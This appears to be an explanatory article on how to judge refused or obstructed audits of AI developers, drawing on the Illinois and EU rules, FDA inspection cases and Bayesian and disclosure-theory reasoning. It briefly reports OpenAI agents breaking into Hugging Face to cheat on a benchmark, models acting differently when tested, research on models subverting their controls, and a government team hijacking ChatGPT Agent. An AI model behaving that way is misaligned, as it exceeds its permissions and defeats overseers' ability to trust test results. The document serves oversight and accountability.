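# How to interpret refused or obstructed audits of AI developers

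## Who audits AI developers and what they may ask to see

In an audit of an AI developer, an outsider checks whether the company's claims about its models are true, or whether it follows the rules that bind it. The auditor may be a private audit firm, a nonprofit research group, an expert appointed by a regulator or an international inspector, and all of them depend on what the developer lets them see. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a proposal for finding misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend) in models not yet on the market. METR wrote that the people doing the experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let METR examine a single training run and conceded in a footnote that this was less than METR had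 proposed, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

If METR finds nothing alarming, its result will apply to only one run because of the limit described in that footnote. It will not show whether other runs went wrong, and it would be a mistake to read the report as a check of OpenAI as a whole. The footnote does not show that OpenAI has anything to hide, or that it broke a duty, since METR had only proposed the wider survey and had no right to it.

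### What auditors ask for

The finished model is the easiest thing to test, and auditors can sometimes do so without anyone's permission. The evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include tests of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, that METR ran with no company involvement. Such tests show how the model responds to an outsider's prompts. With the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, an auditor can also examine its internal workings or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. Checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, show when a behaviour first appeared.

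Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), gave three reasons why evaluators need access to more than the final checkpoint. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo's example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. This happened well before any final checkpoint existed. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

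To examine conduct inside the company, the auditor needs transcripts of what the models did and records of which alarms the company's monitors raised and how staff responded. Training records (the data, the tasks, what earned a reward) can help explain why a model behaved as it did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's approach to investigating an incident, which combines transcripts, staff interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, in order to tell an isolated failure from a wider problem.

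Compute records show how much computing went into each model, which can determine whether a law applies at all. Several American state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Auditors who visit the data centre can check the records against the machines, and may find a training run that the developer left out. They can also see how well the company guards the model weights against theft.

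Auditors may also ask for records of decisions and interviews with employees. Minutes, release approvals and internal messages show whether managers followed the company's own safety policy and what they knew when they approved a release. Interviews help the auditor work out what else to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

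Auditors also need enough time, because they can have access to every file and still not get through them all. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had a total of six days on site. They faced so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones.

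### Access by agreement

An access right is the contract, law or agreement that entitles an auditor to see something. Much of the outside testing of AI models has depended on the developer's consent. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that it first thought could not be exploited, then combined them with a hijacking of the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI also gave private evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

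In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged "employee-like access" for them. OpenAI then published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and its commitment is too general to establish which logs a particular auditor may open, so a contract has to specify them.

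OpenAI announced such contracts on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented them as support for its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes. The four assessors have quite different terms.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". The team is studying subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions and the behaviour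 its monitors flagged. OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible or to protect security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. METR may sample checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the run's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those limits. A second, broader assessment of the monitors themselves is waiting for agreement on its scope.

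Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks on site to review the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models after the main training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two plan another engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results feed into release decisions. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right.

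Von Arx pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Thezvi pointed out that none has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak may well have a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, and the gap he describes is visible in the published terms. OpenAI responded, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

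Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that a developer can go further. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and only METR is in the top one. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays directly and already had a joint business group with. You can therefore tell little from the title "embedded evaluator" about how independent an evaluator is or how much it may see.

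### Access by law

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 7 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the Act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

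The auditor must have all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, as Latham & Watkins explained in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. What else they include is open to argument. The audit tests compliance with the Act, so a developer could say that model weights have no bearing on whether it filed its incident reports on time. For some kinds of material, the auditor can fairly reply that its report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, and that this is hard to judge from published documents alone.

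The European Union gives comparable powers to the regulator itself. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable models that other products build on. Under Article 92, the Commission may also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

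Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), of 20 July 2026, sets out how such a request works. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the tools, the components, the conditions and a time limit. It may add minimum levels of performance, latency and throughput, so that a provider cannot comply in name with a connection too slow to test anything. The access may extend to:

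- the source code and the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system's state during an interaction, which the evaluators may inspect and also modify;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and possibly more.

The provider must deliver all this without undue delay and within the time limit, free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' use of the model. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' prompts, learn what they are looking for, and adjust the model or prepare its defence before they finish.

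These powers have limits. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission may order logging disabled only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Article 2 also concerns the model and the systems around it. Its list does not mention interviews or internal messages, so "employee-level" means something narrower there than in the debate about OpenAI, where much of the complaint is about access to colleagues and Slack. A request for access does not imply an accusation, because the Commission may use its powers of investigation before it opens proceedings.

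The two laws differ most in who controls the conditions. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, may watch the auditor work, and may impose security protocols: review on the company's premises, confidentiality terms, and restrictions on taking notes or on copying and removing material. An auditor who can read ten thousand log entries but not copy them may be unable to find a pattern in them. In the EU the Commission chooses the experts and checks their ties to any provider over at least the preceding 12 months. The provider may object in writing that an expert fails the criteria, and the Commission may tell the provider to stop watching the experts' work. Both laws protect trade secrets, the European one by binding the experts to confidentiality and secure handling.

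### Three findings to keep apart

When an auditor does not get what it asked for, it may be unable to verify the claim. The developer may also have committed an access breach, by violating its duty to let the auditor see the material, or a substantive violation, by breaking the safety, security or reporting rule that the audit was meant to check.

Under the Act, a hypothetical Illinois developer in 2028 must follow its own published safety framework. In that framework, the developer promises that staff will review every serious alert from the monitors on its internal models within a day. The auditor asks for the alert log for March.

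Suppose a storage fault wiped the log before the audit began, no rule required the developer to keep a copy, and staff had reviewed every alert. The auditor could not verify the promise, but the developer breached neither the duty of access nor the framework. Now suppose the log survives and the developer refuses to hand it over, although the auditor reasonably needs it. The auditor gets a complete copy from the contractor that runs the monitoring service, and it shows that every alert was promptly reviewed. The auditor can verify the promise and the developer followed the framework, but the refusal still breached the duty of access. If the developer instead produces the log the same afternoon, and it contains forty serious alerts that nobody opened, the developer has cooperated fully with the audit but committed a substantive violation of the framework.

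The source of the access right matters to the second finding. If OpenAI withholds a document that Apollo asks for, on a ground that their agreement allows, Apollo may be unable to verify one of its four claims, but OpenAI has not breached the access agreement. Altman's public pledge of employee-like access does not change this by itself, because it is weaker than a contract that names the material.

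In Illinois, the harder case is when the developer has the only copy of the log. The auditor can then record that it could not verify the promise, and can also record an access breach if the log was reasonably necessary. It is still unknown whether anyone read the alerts in March.

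## What counts as refusing or obstructing an audit

An auditor who doesn't receive a requested record, such as the alert log for March, has to explain why. The developer may have refused, sent only half the log, sent February's instead, promised it every week for two months without delivering it, or lost it before the audit began. Only some of these are access breaches, so an auditor who calls them all refusals will accuse some developers unfairly.

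### Forms of obstruction

To refuse an audit is to openly decline to give access that the auditor requested. To obstruct one is to defeat or weaken it without openly refusing. Drug inspectors have long experience of both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, many of them abroad, and publishes the letters it sends to warn firms about violations.

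A delay obstructs an audit when access comes too late to be useful, or too late for the auditor to complete all of the work. *Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that an FDA investigator asked Wockhardt, an Indian drug maker, at least six times for the test data on one tablet. The company produced the data several days later, at the closing meeting, without explanation.

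With partial access, the auditor sees some of the material but not enough to answer the question. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from the AI industry. HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and hiring, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also controlled the audit's scope, handled publicity about the results, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. In the second example, social scientists tried to work with Facebook to obtain data. The company replied slowly and released incomplete data, which the researchers could not decipher because it lacked a clear data dictionary (the key that explains what each field means).

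The Facebook data may have been the more misleading of the two, because someone reading a list of what the company supplied could mistake an unreadable file for access. But both arrangements were voluntary, so neither company necessarily broke a duty.

A developer can also hand over everything but set conditions that make the material hard to use, such as requiring the auditor to read it in a reading room without taking notes.

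In a substitution, the developer shows the auditor something other than what was asked for. The Wockhardt investigator noticed torn records in a waste area and asked an employee to bring them. The employee brought different papers and claimed there were no others. The investigator went back to the waste area and found the torn records in another bag.

Concealment means hiding that the material exists. Wockhardt, for example, was making a product for export to the United States, and the FDA learned of it only when its investigators came across it.

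Destroying records leaves no one able to examine the evidence. When the investigator found unlabelled vials, a Wockhardt analyst began emptying them into a sink. At Intas, another Indian firm, an analyst poured acetic acid into a bin of weighing slips, according to the FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023). Inspectors who gave Windlas Healthcare 30 minutes' notice arrived to find employees carting away bags of shredded documents, according to *Shredding Key Documents and Leading Investigators to Incorrect Rooms*.

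Retaliation means punishing people for auditing or for helping an auditor, and it does harm mainly by discouraging later audits. Among the cases that Raji and colleagues list, New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. Companies in such disputes often allege violations of privacy or intellectual property, and sometimes they may be right, so a lawyer's letter alone does not prove that a company meant to retaliate.

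### Four tests

An auditor can be left just as empty-handed by a developer that has done nothing wrong. The developer may be unable to produce the material, may have a reasoned objection to the request, or may have declined an invitation that nobody bound it to accept. Four questions, asked in order, tell these situations apart from refusal and obstruction:

1. Was there an access right?
2. Did the request fall within it?
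3. Did the developer meet the request in substance and on time?
4. If not, who prevented it?

If no law, contract or agreement entitled the auditor to the material, the developer has declined an invitation, and the refusal is not an access breach. METR's proposal for a wider survey at OpenAI was such an invitation. METR can say publicly that it wanted a wider survey, and readers can judge the refusal for themselves.

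Even where a right of access exists, the developer may dispute that it covers a particular request, as an Illinois developer might if asked for its model weights. This is a reasoned objection and a normal part of auditing, provided that the developer explains it, hands over whatever it does not dispute, keeps the disputed material intact, and accepts the decision of whoever has authority to settle the dispute. If the decision goes against the developer and it still withholds the material, it has refused.

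Objecting to the auditor also differs from refusing an audit. When a provider objects in writing to an expert, the European Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves its case "manifestly and unequivocally". The Commission's regulation does not provide for suspending access in the meantime. A provider that objects has therefore complied if it still opens the interface on time, but probably not if it keeps the interface shut until it gets an answer.

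To meet a request in substance, a developer has to give the auditor enough to answer the question behind it. The amount of material is a poor guide to this, because a two-page log might show whether anyone read the alerts in March, while a thousand pages of policy will not.

The last question separates obstruction from inability. The storage fault that wiped the March log was a plain case of inability. But a developer cannot plead an inability that it created, for instance by wiping the log after the request arrived. Nor can it escape by leaving the refusal to a contractor that acts on its instructions. (A government may also order a developer to withhold something, which makes the decision the state's.)

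Responsibility can be hard to assign when several companies are involved. On 15 March 2024, people at the registered address of Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals in India refused to let the FDA in, according to the FDA's *Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2025). Inspectors got in five days later but did not receive complete test data, equipment logbooks or records of changes to the process. Representatives of both Jagsonpal and its contract manufacturer were present when the inspectors asked for these, but the FDA addressed its warning to Jagsonpal. An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could be in a similar position. An auditor would need to know whether the cloud company obstructed the audit on its own and whether the developer could have overruled it.

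If an auditor asks who was to blame before checking whether it had a right to see a document, it can spend weeks arguing about bad faith when it had no such right.

### The FDA's categories

The most developed official taxonomy is the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), which covers four kinds of conduct during inspections. One act may fall under several of them. For most of the four, the guidance also lists explanations that the FDA might accept.

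| Kind of conduct | Examples | Explanations the FDA might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying | The firm will not agree to a start date, leaves the investigator in a conference room without documents or staff, or produces records late | The factory wants the visit to coincide with its one production run that month; the records are off site, very numerous or in need of translation |
| Denying | The firm turns the investigator away, falsely claims that it makes no drugs, or sends its staff home and reports that nothing is in production | On an unannounced visit, the right staff are not immediately available, or the plant is closed for scheduled maintenance |
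| Limiting | The firm halts production so that nobody can observe it, blocks necessary photographs, or removes columns from a spreadsheet | The investigator lacks the safety training that the area requires; photography would harm the product |
| Refusing entry or inspection | The firm leaves an area locked, ignores attempts to schedule a visit, or does not answer calls although staff are plainly at work | The guidance gives no examples |

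Refusal here includes passive behaviour as well as an open "no", so a firm that never answers a request has refused it. This is sensible because firms could otherwise ignore unwelcome requests without being counted as refusing.

Under the guidance, the FDA's judgment also depends heavily on what the firm knew in advance. If an investigator arrives unannounced and the plant is closed for maintenance, the FDA may accept this. If the firm had agreed to the date and then reveals that operations have shut down, the FDA may treat it as a delay unless the firm has a reasonable explanation. Similarly, if an AI developer has known for a month which training run the auditor wants to watch, it has less excuse for suddenly pausing that run.

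The FDA considers it unreasonable to black out information that it may inspect, but generally reasonable to black out information beyond its authority, such as most pricing and personnel data. It interprets that authority as covering whatever is "reasonably necessary to achieve the objective of the inspection", which is close to the wording of the Illinois law on AI audits. Several of the FDA's examples would also apply to AI with little change. A firm limits an inspection if it exports a report without all the data fields, or locks a worksheet so that investigators cannot search, sort or analyse it. An AI developer could do the same to a log of model transcripts.

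A firm with a reasonable explanation for a delay should still agree with the FDA on how long the delay will last. An explanation the FDA accepts excuses the firm, but the investigator still has not seen the records.

The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a statute. Under section 351(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the place that made or held it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit one. Congress added this rule for drugs in 2012 and extended it to medical devices in 2017. Adulteration usually means contamination or bad manufacturing, but here the refusal is a deemed violation, which means the law treats it as a substantive violation without proof that anything is wrong with the drug. The U.S. Code also separately prohibits refusing entry or inspection.

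The FDA applied the rule to a Chinese manufacturer after an inspection in March 2024. The firm gave inspectors production records with the critical process settings blacked out, saying that top management required it to protect them. It supplied a list of corrective actions for 2024 only, although the inspectors had asked for those since 2016. It also barred photographs of two dirty filling machines and kept the inspectors out of a manufacturing room. The inspectors warned several times that they would record a refusal, and the firm acknowledged each warning, according to the FDA's *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024). The FDA told the firm that its drugs were adulterated because it had limited or refused the inspection, and that the agency might withhold approval of new applications until inspectors could confirm compliance. The FDA had already put the firm's products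 on an import alert.

That letter also shows how the three findings can be confused. The inspectors saw residue on machines that the firm had labelled clean, which is direct evidence of a substantive violation. The letter then lists a second manufacturing violation, inadequate procedures for controlling production, because the limits on the inspection had left the firm without data to show that its process worked. All the inspectors had established about that process was that they could not check it. The FDA can defend this inference if the firm has a duty to prove that its process works, but an AI auditor should not make the same inference where the law imposes no such duty on developers.

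### Hard cases

Suppose a developer deletes its monitoring logs after 30 days under a routine policy, and the auditor asks for them on day 45. If no rule required the developer to keep them longer, and it did not know that an audit would need them, this is inability. If the auditor asked on day 20 and the developer let the deletion run on day 30, the developer destroyed the records, even though the deletion was automatic. The case is harder to judge if the developer knows that an annual audit is coming and keeps the 30-day policy anyway. That could breach a duty to keep records, if there is one. Without such a duty, the auditor should look at when the developer adopted the policy and whether it stores less sensitive logs for longer.

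Even a seemingly generous cap on queries can be too low for a test to be useful. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 queries, an evaluator has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the evaluator has a right to test for behaviour this rare, a developer that caps queries at 1,000 effectively denies that right. The European Commission's rule against constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation appears to be aimed at this problem. But if the evaluator signed a contract for 1,000 queries, the developer has complied with it, and the evaluator should report how weak the evidence of safety is if the test finds nothing dangerous.

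FDA guidance offers the closest precedents for a developer that postpones a site visit by ten days for security clearance. A firm may keep an investigator out of a sterile area until the investigator follows its documented gowning procedures, or out of a hazardous area until the investigator has the legally required safety training. Both rules existed before the investigator arrived and serve a purpose unrelated to the inspection. A developer has a similarly good explanation if it clears every visitor the same way, starts the paperwork at once and sends documents in the meantime. The delay still matters if the auditor wanted to watch a training run that will finish in eight days. The auditor could then suggest an escorted visit, and the developer's response would be evidence of whether it is obstructing the audit.

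Interviews with a company lawyer present are harder to classify. If the agreement promises private interviews, the lawyer's presence breaches it. If the agreement doesn't address this, the auditor has had access to the employee but may not have heard what the employee would have said alone. An engineer who thinks managers ignored an alert, for example, may hesitate to say so in front of the company's lawyer. But it would be wrong to treat the lawyer's presence alone as obstruction, because the lawyer may be there to protect legal advice that the auditor has no right to hear.

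A lawyer's attendance at an employee's interview becomes obstruction when the lawyer answers for the employee or stops the employee from answering questions the auditor is entitled to ask.

A developer might also supply a checkpoint that differs from the deployed model. If it presents the checkpoint as the deployed model, this is substitution, even if nobody meant to deceive. If it labels the checkpoint accurately and the auditor accepts it, there is no obstruction, but the results apply only to the checkpoint. Small differences can matter, because a little extra training may change how often a model refuses dangerous requests. An auditor with access to both sets of weights can compute a digital fingerprint of each, and the fingerprints will differ if even one weight does. Even if they match, the product may behave differently from the tested model because of filters and instructions stored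 outside the weights.

Finally, suppose a volunteer evaluator publishes a critical report and the developer does not invite it back. This is not a refusal, because the evaluator had no right to a second round. The developer may simply have preferred someone else, or it may have been retaliating. An internal message linking the decision to the report would be evidence of retaliation, as would a pattern in which only critics lose their access. Retaliation would still not be an access breach, but it would be a good reason to doubt the favourable reports of the evaluators who remain.

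### Obstruction that the auditor does not notice

An auditor who is openly refused at least knows what is missing, and can ask again, look for another source, or warn readers that it could not check a claim. If the auditor does not notice an obstruction, it will do none of these things and may tell the public that the developer is following its rules.

Careful sampling does not protect an auditor from a developer that removes records beforehand. Suppose a developer has 10,000 alert records, and staff never opened 500 of them. An auditor who draws 100 at random has less than a 1% chance of missing all the unopened ones, so a sample with none would be strong evidence that staff review nearly everything. If the developer removes the 500 before the auditor draws the sample, the sample is certain to contain none. The auditor will then draw the same conclusion, though it is false, and a larger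 sample would only make the auditor more confident in it.

There is some evidence that this happens in ordinary audits. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits by the accounting firm PwC that had missed several major violations. The analysis attributed this partly to managers who screened information and interviews before the auditors got to them, which they could do without refusing anything. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during periods of inspection. Cleaning a ward before a visit is not obstruction, but it can mislead an inspector who assumes the ward is always that clean.

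To find such gaps, the auditor needs a source that the developer has not prepared. In the sample of alerts, a count from the monitoring contractor would show that 500 records were missing. At Windlas, live camera feeds showed production staff hurriedly signing documents and passing them to one another. This prompted the inspector to ask to go there, but the firm led the inspector to the wrong area, according to *Shredding Key Documents and Leading Investigators to Incorrect Rooms*. The firm blamed an incorrect procedure for camera locations, which two of its quality staff had approved about a week before the inspection.

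All the known cases of obstruction were caught, so they cannot show how often obstruction succeeds. The Wockhardt investigator found the substituted papers by returning to a waste area and looking in a second bag. A developer that filters a database before exporting it may leave no such evidence.

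## How much a refusal raises the probability of a violation

Suppose the Illinois developer refuses to hand over its only copy of the March log. The refusal suggests that nobody read the alerts if developers that did read theirs almost always hand over the log when asked, but the auditor learns nothing about the alerts if those developers refuse as often as everyone else. The auditor can calculate how much the refusal raises the probability that nobody read the alerts using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

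### Bayes' rule applied to a refusal

Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 developers for such a log, and 100 of them have broken the rule on reviewing alerts. Before any of them answers, the probability that a given developer is a violator (the prior) is 10%. If 60% of the violators and 20% of the compliant developers refuse, the auditor gets 60 refusals from violators and 180 from compliant developers. Since 60 of the 240 refusals come from violators, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 25%.

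With V for a violation, C for compliance and R for a refusal, the rule is:

P(V given R) = P(R given V) × P(V) ÷ [P(R given V) × P(V) + P(R given C) × P(C)]

In this example, the probability that a refusing developer broke the rule is 0.06 ÷ 0.24, or 25%. The first figure is the share of all developers that broke the rule and refused, and the second is the share that refused, whether or not they broke it. Most refusals come from compliant developers because there are nine times as many of them as violators.

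The calculation is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a violator is to refuse than a compliant developer, here 60% ÷ 20%, or 3. The auditor multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is 25% again. If only 5% of compliant developers refuse, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises to 57%. If both groups refuse at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, even if nearly everyone refuses. The economist Paul Milgrom called such a signal neutral in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

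The same refusal leads to very different conclusions from different priors:

| Probability of a violation before the refusal | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 92% |

People often give the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard model of this error, in which a person raises the prior odds to a power below one before multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. An auditor who took the square root of the prior odds in the main example would start from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9, and would put the probability of a violation at 50% instead of the correct 25%.

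Consent also changes the probability of a violation, even before anyone inspects the log. In the main example, 40 violators and 720 compliant developers hand over the log, so the probability that a consenting developer is a violator falls from 10% to about 5%. Averaged over all 1,000 developers, the revised probabilities still equal 10%, because the auditor still knows only that 100 of them are violators. If either refusal or consent raises the probability, the other must lower it, so an auditor can't claim both that a refusal suggests guilt and that consent suggests the developer had time to clean up.

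These refusal rates are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured them for AI developers, and doing so would be hard. A researcher would need a record of every request and answer, and would also need to know what the refusers were withholding, which auditors seldom find out. This uncertainty greatly affects the result. If 60% of violators refuse, and the rate among compliant developers could be anything from 5% to 50%, a refusal could raise a 10% prior to anywhere from 12% to 57%.

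Of the two rates, the one among compliant developers usually deserves more of the auditor's attention. Even if every violator refused, instead of 60% of them, the probability in the main example would rise only from 25% to 36%. Cutting refusals by compliant developers from 20% to 5% raises it to 57%. It is therefore more useful to ask why an innocent developer might refuse than to ask how badly a guilty one wants to. (An offer of restricted access sharpens the inference for this reason, since it takes away some of the innocent motives.)

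A refusal on its own will rarely come close to proving a violation. To raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 95%, the auditor would need a likelihood ratio of 171. Even if all violators refused, fewer than 6 in every 1,000 compliant developers would have to do the same.

How much a refusal raises the probability of a violation depends on the request and on how the developer fails to meet it. Many careful companies might refuse to let their model weights leave the building, so that refusal is weak evidence of a violation. Very few compliant developers would delete an alert log the day after an auditor asked for it, so a deletion is much stronger evidence than an open refusal with stated reasons.

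### The argument that silence reveals the worst

Economists have an argument that, under certain conditions, a refusal proves the worst about the party refusing. If those conditions held, most of this arithmetic would be unnecessary. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits the argument to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980, and to Grossman and Milgrom in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose each developer has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it handles alerts, with all scores equally common. Each developer knows its score and can prove it by opening its log. If they all stay silent at first, the auditor's best guess for each is the average, 50. Developers above 50 do better by proving their scores, so they open their logs. Those still silent now average 25, which gives developers between 25 and 50 a reason to open theirs. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to about 6.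 This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only developers with nothing to gain from disclosure are those with a score of 0, so the auditor can read any silence as a zero.

Milgrom proved the result without the step-by-step argument. In his model, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how much of it to buy. The salesman can always show everything, so he never has to accept an estimate below the product's true worth. The buyer understands the salesman's motives, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. If no estimate is too low and the estimates are right on average, none can be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom also mentioned a regulated firm that tries to influence its regulator by choosing what data to provide.

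Applied to an audit, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

- The developer has the evidence, and the auditor knows that it does.
- Showing the evidence costs the developer nothing.
- The developer can hide evidence but can't fake it, and the auditor can tell when something is missing.
- The auditor can take in everything the developer shows.
- A better record always brings the developer better treatment.
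- The auditor thinks the worst of whatever is missing, and the developer expects this.

Withheld information is easier to notice in an audit than in a market. A shopper may never learn that a manufacturer tested its product, but an auditor who asked for the March log knows they didn't receive it. The other conditions are harder to meet.

### When disclosure has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 each asked what happens if disclosure is expensive. The expense may be the work of making the evidence credible, or the harm that follows when competitors or regulators see it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, put the answer into one equation. If P is the score that observers give to silence, then:

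P = the average score of those whose score is below P + cost

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, proving a score takes 15 points off its value to the developer, and observers credit silent developers with their average score, P. Developers scoring below P + 15 do better by staying silent. Their average is half of P + 15, which equals P only when P is 15, so every developer scoring below 30 stays silent. A developer scoring exactly 30 would end up with 15 points whether it proved its score or stayed silent.

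Silent developers now have an average score of 15 instead of 0, and some of them are far from the worst. Suppose the law requires a score of at least 10, so that 10% of all developers are violators. Every violator stays silent, but so do the developers with scores between 10 and 30, who are twice as numerous. A silent developer therefore has a 33% chance of being a violator, which is much higher than the prior of 10%. Still, two out of three silent developers have broken no rule.

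Disclosure also hurts some developers more than others, and the auditor usually can't observe how much. If it doesn't hurt half the developers and hurts the rest as much as losing 30 points, the same equation gives a silent developer a score of about 21. A developer in the first group then discloses any score above 21, while one in the second stays silent up to 51. The auditor will therefore see the log of a developer in the first group that scored 25 but get a refusal from one in the second that scored 50. Bertomeu and colleagues found signs of such differences in companies' forecasts of their own earnings. A substantial share of the forecasts were bad news, which companies would have kept to themselves if they all faced the same fixed cost.

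A company with unusually good defences against theft may have the most to lose if a rival or an attacker learns how they work. In that case, a refusal to describe defences would be weaker evidence of bad security, and might not be evidence of it at all.

A better record also doesn't always bring better treatment. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a price. If she proves that it is worth a lot, the seller can charge her more. When the recipient can use evidence against whoever provides it, the theory allows anything from full disclosure to none. An AI developer could be in this position if it had reviewed every alert on time but expected the regulator to use the log to open an unrelated case.

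Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can continue to the end even when disclosure is costly, if very bad outcomes are common enough. Observers must then allow for the possibility that a silent party is hiding a disaster, and they judge silence so harshly that even parties with poor records would rather bear the cost of proving that theirs is not that bad. Moderate costs are therefore a weaker excuse for refusing an audit when the developer might be concealing something catastrophic, provided that silence lowers its standing with someone whose opinion matters to it.

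### When there may be nothing to disclose

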